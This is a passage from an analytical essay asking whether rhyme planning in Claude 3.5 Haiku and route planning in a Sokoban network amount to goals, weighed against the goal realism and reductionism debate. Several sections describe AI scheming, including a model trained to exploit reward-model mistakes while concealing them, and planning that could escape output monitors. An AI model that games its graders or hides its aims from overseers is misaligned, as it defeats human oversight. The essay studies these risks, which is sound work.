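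The successful routes show sensitivity to means, since the walls determine which moves lead to a given place. But the edit may have changed a belief rather than the goal, by making the network act as if the cheese were somewhere else. In support of this reading, Mini and colleagues found that subtracting the difference between the activations with and without cheese often had the same effect as hiding the cheese from the network. The maze therefore has the same ambiguity between belief and goal as the poems.

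The evidence from Sokoban is stronger. In this puzzle, a player pushes four boxes onto four targets, and a bad push can make the level unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained a network to play it by rewarding good play. For each square, a probe could read from the network's activations whether the network would push a box off that square, and in which direction. These readings usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

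The researchers then edited the routes in 200 levels that offered a short and a long route for pushing one box to a target. They added the probe's direction for "never" along the short route, and its direction for a push towards the long route at the start of the long route. The network solved 56% to 81% of the levels by the long route, depending on the layer, compared with 4% to 32% with random directions. Edits to the network's own walking route succeeded at least 90% of the time.

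In these edits, Bush and colleagues changed the intermediate steps and found that the network still usually reached the end. In the rhyme edits, Lindsey's team instead changed the ending and examined the words before it.

They also tested persistence by adding a wall across a planned route after the first move. In all five examples they show, the network formed a new route for the same box over the next few moves, although walls had never moved during its training. When they removed a wall to open a shortcut, the network used it in three of five examples. They chose these examples by hand and don't report how often either result occurs.

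The Sokoban network also sometimes changes a box's target so that it can solve the whole puzzle. In one level, it first planned to push two boxes to the same target. One of them couldn't reach any other target, so the network redirected the other box. Haiku didn't make this kind of correction when "green" broke the rhyme, although the Sokoban network's bad plan didn't come from an edit.

The network also plans better with more time. Bush and colleagues built levels in which the obvious first push blocks a corridor that the network will need later. To solve at least half of these levels, the network needed no extra time when the corridor was two squares long, but three extra steps of computation before moving when it was 14 squares long. The probe showed the network's route growing backwards from the far end of the corridor. When the route reached the entrance, the network changed its first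 push.

The Sokoban network learned from rewards in a single puzzle game, so we can't infer from its results how a language model treats a planned word. Bush and colleagues also edited routes and added walls in separate experiments. In Sokoban, the closest equivalent of a persistence test for poems would be to edit a route and then block it.

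## Does a planned word count as a goal of the model?

If Claude 3.5 Haiku passed every test for instrumental replanning, we would know that it wrote "hop and bounce" in order to end the line in "rabbit". "Rabbit" would then be a goal in a thin sense, because the model chose other words to reach it. But people who worry about the goals of AI systems usually mean something that lasts longer and guides behaviour in many situations.

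### A target for one line

A planned word can be compared with a goal that researchers deliberately trained into a model. Lindsey and colleagues examined such a model alongside their work on poems. Another Anthropic team had trained it on made-up documents about the mistakes of reward models, the automated graders that score a language model's answers during training. The documents said, for example, that the graders favour recipes with chocolate. The team then trained the model to exploit some of the listed mistakes and penalised it for mentioning them. The model also began to exploit mistakes it hadn't been trained to exploit, such as a preference for poems that end with a verse about the poem itself.

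The two cases differ most in how long the internal state is active. Haiku's "rabbit" features are active only at the line break, and their effect is over by the end of the line. In the model with the hidden goal, a feature for the graders' mistakes was active in all 100 short conversations the researchers tried, but in only one when they presented the same messages without the chat format.

The hidden goal also affects a wider range of behaviour than a planned "rabbit", which affects one line. After listing some law schools, the model told the user to call 911 if they ever witnessed a crime (42% of answers) or to vote (56%). Suppressing the features related to the graders' mistakes cut these figures to 6% and 0%. The same edit reduced the probability of the extra verse at the end of a poem from about 48% to 12%.

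"Rabbit" also comes from the task, because the prompt asks for a rhyming couplet and the couplet's first line ends in "grab it". This doesn't rule it out as a goal, since someone who goes out for bread because a friend asked still has the goal of buying bread. But that person's goal ends once they've bought the bread, whereas the model with the hidden goal pursues it in conversations on topics as different as law schools and soup.

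People also reveal their goals by what they give up for them. Haiku's edited lines no longer rhymed, but there is no sign that the model weighed the rhyme against the new word. When asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup, the other model said "Chocolate" instead of giving a good answer. The hidden goal only partly explains this. Suppressing the features for the graders' mistakes changed the answer to "vegetables", but "chocolate" came mostly from ordinary recipe features, apparently a habit the model had picked up in training.

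A model's effort toward a goal may be easier to measure than what it sacrifices for it. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) describes a method that first estimates what an agent can do, then checks how much of that ability it uses for a given task. Researchers could ask Haiku in the prompt to end its lines in "green" or "rabbit" and compare its success rate with the 70% that the edits achieved across 25 poems. If Haiku nearly always succeeded when asked, the edited target would be a fairly weak influence by comparison.

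### Goal realism and goal reductionism

The soup answer raises the question of whether a goal is more than a collection of habits. Two sides of a debate about scheming give different answers. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) defines schemers as AI systems that perform well in training as part of a plan to gain power later. He puts the probability of scheming at about 25% for advanced, goal-directed systems trained with standard methods. One of his reasons is that a much wider variety of goals would motivate scheming than would make a non-schemer perform well.

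Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that this way of counting would also predict that neural networks fail to generalise, because there are far more ways for a network to memorise its training examples and fail on new ones than to generalise. Yet networks usually generalise. They put the chance of scheming arising spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

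They also argue against a view of goals that could be used to defend the counting argument. **Goal realism**, as they define it, holds that a goal is a distinct internal state from which an AI's behaviour follows, and so is fundamental in explaining that behaviour. **Goal reductionism** holds that talk of goals is a way of sorting patterns of behaviour. On this view, the AI learns many habits that different contexts trigger, and people may find it convenient to summarise them as a goal.

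In the realist picture, an AI has a "goal slot" and an engine that pursues whatever is in the slot. Belrose and Pope take this picture from Carlsmith, who describes it but doesn't assume it is accurate. Carlsmith calls such a system "clean" and thinks "messy" goal-directedness is quite likely, with desires, beliefs, skills and habits tangled together.

Belrose and Pope argue that a goal slot would be inefficient. An engine that can pursue any goal has to keep information that is useless for the current one, and training a whole network for a task generally works better than assembling it from reusable parts. This makes a slot less likely but doesn't rule one out, since evolution also shaped animals as wholes and they still have distinct organs.

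They also argue that a goal can't change without changing behaviour in some possible situation, which they take as a sign that behaviour is more basic than goals. They concede that someone could instead reduce goals directly to brain states. In a language model, the equivalent would be states of the network, which the editing experiments change.

One reader praised the essay's main point but called its attempt to do away with goals "terrible greedy reductionism". Belrose later replied that the section on goal realism was a fallback for readers who still accept some form of the counting argument. The case against the counting argument therefore doesn't depend on whether goals are real internal states.

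### What each side can take from the edits

A realist can point out that the planned word behaves like a small goal slot. Lindsey and colleagues located it and replaced "rabbit" with "green", and Haiku wrote a different line to reach the new word, without any retraining. This matches Carlsmith's description of changing a goal in a clean system, where the content of the slot changes and the engine smoothly switches to the new objective. The result also challenges the claim that behaviour comes first and talk of goals comes later, because the researchers changed the internal state first and could predict how the line would probably end.

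But a replaceable internal setting isn't necessarily a goal of the system that contains it. A satnav stores its destination in one place, where anyone can change it, and the destination determines every turn the device recommends. Most people would still say the destination is the driver's goal, not the satnav's.

Belrose and Pope give an example that fits the poems better. They imagine a hospital system in which a language model proposes many plans for an operation, a classifier estimates each plan's risk of leading to a malpractice lawsuit, and the system picks the plan with the lowest estimated risk. They expect the system to find plans that fool the classifier, such as having staff clean the operating room forever and never operate. Although the system has an explicit objective inside it, they don't expect it to blackmail the hospital's managers into cancelling surgery, however many plans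 it searches.

On one account, the inner objective works less like the system's true goal and more like a Bayesian update on the plans the language model would have proposed anyway. The planned word might similarly make second lines that end in "green" more likely, without otherwise changing how Haiku writes them. A reductionist can therefore accept that the planned word is real and has effects, and still deny that Haiku wants anything.

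The reductionist can also point out that these targets are limited. They are short-lived, and Hanna and Ameisen conclude that models learn to plan piecemeal, with separate circuits for separate tasks. That looks more like a set of learned habits than a single mechanism that can pursue any goal.

This evidence comes mostly from small models, though, and Carlsmith treats the difference between habits and flexible goal pursuit as a matter of degree. He calls systems at the habit end "sphex-ish", after a wasp whose seemingly purposeful routines break down when someone interferes with them. Humans are probably somewhere in the middle. They can work out how to do an unfamiliar task, but they also take a cookie just because they walked past the jar. Even if Qwen3 14B is close to the sphex-ish end, larger models may not be.

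The edits don't settle the dispute, because both sides can accept that an internal state changes the line. They disagree about whether calling that state a goal explains anything more.

### Does calling it a goal help us predict the model?

In *True Believers*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981) proposes a way to decide when such descriptions are justified, which he calls the intentional strategy. You treat a system as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and predict that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. Dennett argues that if this reliably predicts a wide range of the system's behaviour, the system really has beliefs and desires, and there is nothing more to having them.

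The strategy of attributing beliefs and desires is justified only if it improves your predictions. You could say that a lectern wants to stay at the centre of the world and believes it is already there, and you would correctly predict that it stays put, but you already knew that it would.

Saying "Haiku wants the line to end in 'green'" is more useful than attributing a desire to the lectern, because it predicts both the ending and a change in the words before it. But "Haiku expects the line to end in 'green'" predicts the same things. Dennett accepts that two interpretations of a system can be about equally good, and that there may then be no fact about which is right. If wanting and expecting gave equally good predictions in every situation, then on this view there would be no further fact about which one Haiku was doing.

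Dennett's standard even lets us say that a thermostat wants the room to be warmer. Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, proposes a stricter standard, which lets us attribute a goal only if it unites behaviour that otherwise has nothing in common. His example is a sea creature that waves its tentacles and brings them to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical. One rule about stimulus and response covers everything it does, so we have no reason to say that it wants food. We would have a reason if it did many different things in many circumstances, and all they had in common was that they usually brought it food.

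Some of Haiku's edited lines fail this standard. A rule like "add 'and green' after another adjective" covers three of the four "green" lines from other poems that Lindsey and colleagues print. No such rule covers both "the path of a lone white rabbit" and pages that "hop and bounce like a rabbit", but two lines are very little evidence.

Rhyming is a better candidate for a goal. "Haiku is trying to finish the couplet with a rhyme" covers many different first lines and endings, while "rabbit" is one way to rhyme. But this description fails after the edit, when Haiku ends the line in "green" regardless of the rhyme. Dennett has a possible answer, because he doesn't expect the strategy to work on a damaged system, any more than a wiring diagram describes an amplifier that has partly melted. If the edit was strong enough to count as damage, the broken rhyme is weak evidence of what Haiku normally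 tries to do.

Rajcic and Søgaard are more sceptical, and conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They give the example of a mouse in a maze that contains no cheese. Nothing the mouse does brings it closer to cheese, so we can't distinguish looking for cheese from wandering at random. "The capital of Texas is Austin" presents a similar problem, because the model would write "is" whatever city it was aiming for.

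They also ask how precisely anyone can specify a goal. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. When Lindsey and colleagues injected "rabbit" and Haiku wrote "like a timid hare", the target might have been a word, an animal or a general theme, so it is hard to say exactly what Haiku's target was. But researchers can count how often a description correctly predicts the next line, so not everything about the target is subjective.

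### From a hidden word to a hidden aim

The researchers themselves use the language of goals. Lindsey and colleagues write that Haiku works backwards "from goal states", and Hanna and Ameisen connect planning with scheming, warning that a model able to plan without writing its plan down could scheme without alerting the people or programs monitoring its output. But they call this ability "nascent" in Qwen3 models with up to 14 billion parameters, where planning several tokens ahead is rare. Because the ability improves with model size, they recommend monitoring it in larger models.

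The argument from planned words to scheming relies partly on two meanings of "hidden". A planned rhyme is hidden only because the model hasn't written it yet, and it appears in the text a few words later. A schemer would have to keep its aim out of the text altogether. To get from the poems to a model like that, we would need several further premises, most of which come from Carlsmith:

- The model chooses its words for their effects, and not just because they fit the ending it predicts.
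- It has an aim that extends beyond the episode, the period over which training pushes it to get results.
- It understands that it is in training and knows what the training rewards.
- It concludes that performing well now will give it, or other AI systems, more power later, and that this will serve its aim.
- It can do enough of this reasoning without writing it down.

The poems support only the last of these, and only slightly. Haiku holds a planned word for one line, while a schemer would have to keep track of a long-term aim and watch for a chance to act on it. Its good behaviour would also have to depend on calculating that behaving well leads to power, so that it could stop behaving well when that chance came.

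Carlsmith suspects that performing well as part of a long-term plan for power takes more goal-directedness than many tasks do. AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft, adapts flexibly to win, but it would have to be much more goal-directed to play well as part of such a plan. A model can likewise write excellent couplets without any aim beyond the couplet.

A model also doesn't need to plan towards a hidden word to pursue a hidden aim. In the attribution graphs for the model trained to please its graders, features for the graders' mistakes combine with features for the topic, such as law or poetry, and promote phrases like "remember" or "And now". Lindsey and colleagues don't report any planned final word in these cases. If a model can act on a concealed aim this way, a search for planned words could miss that aim.
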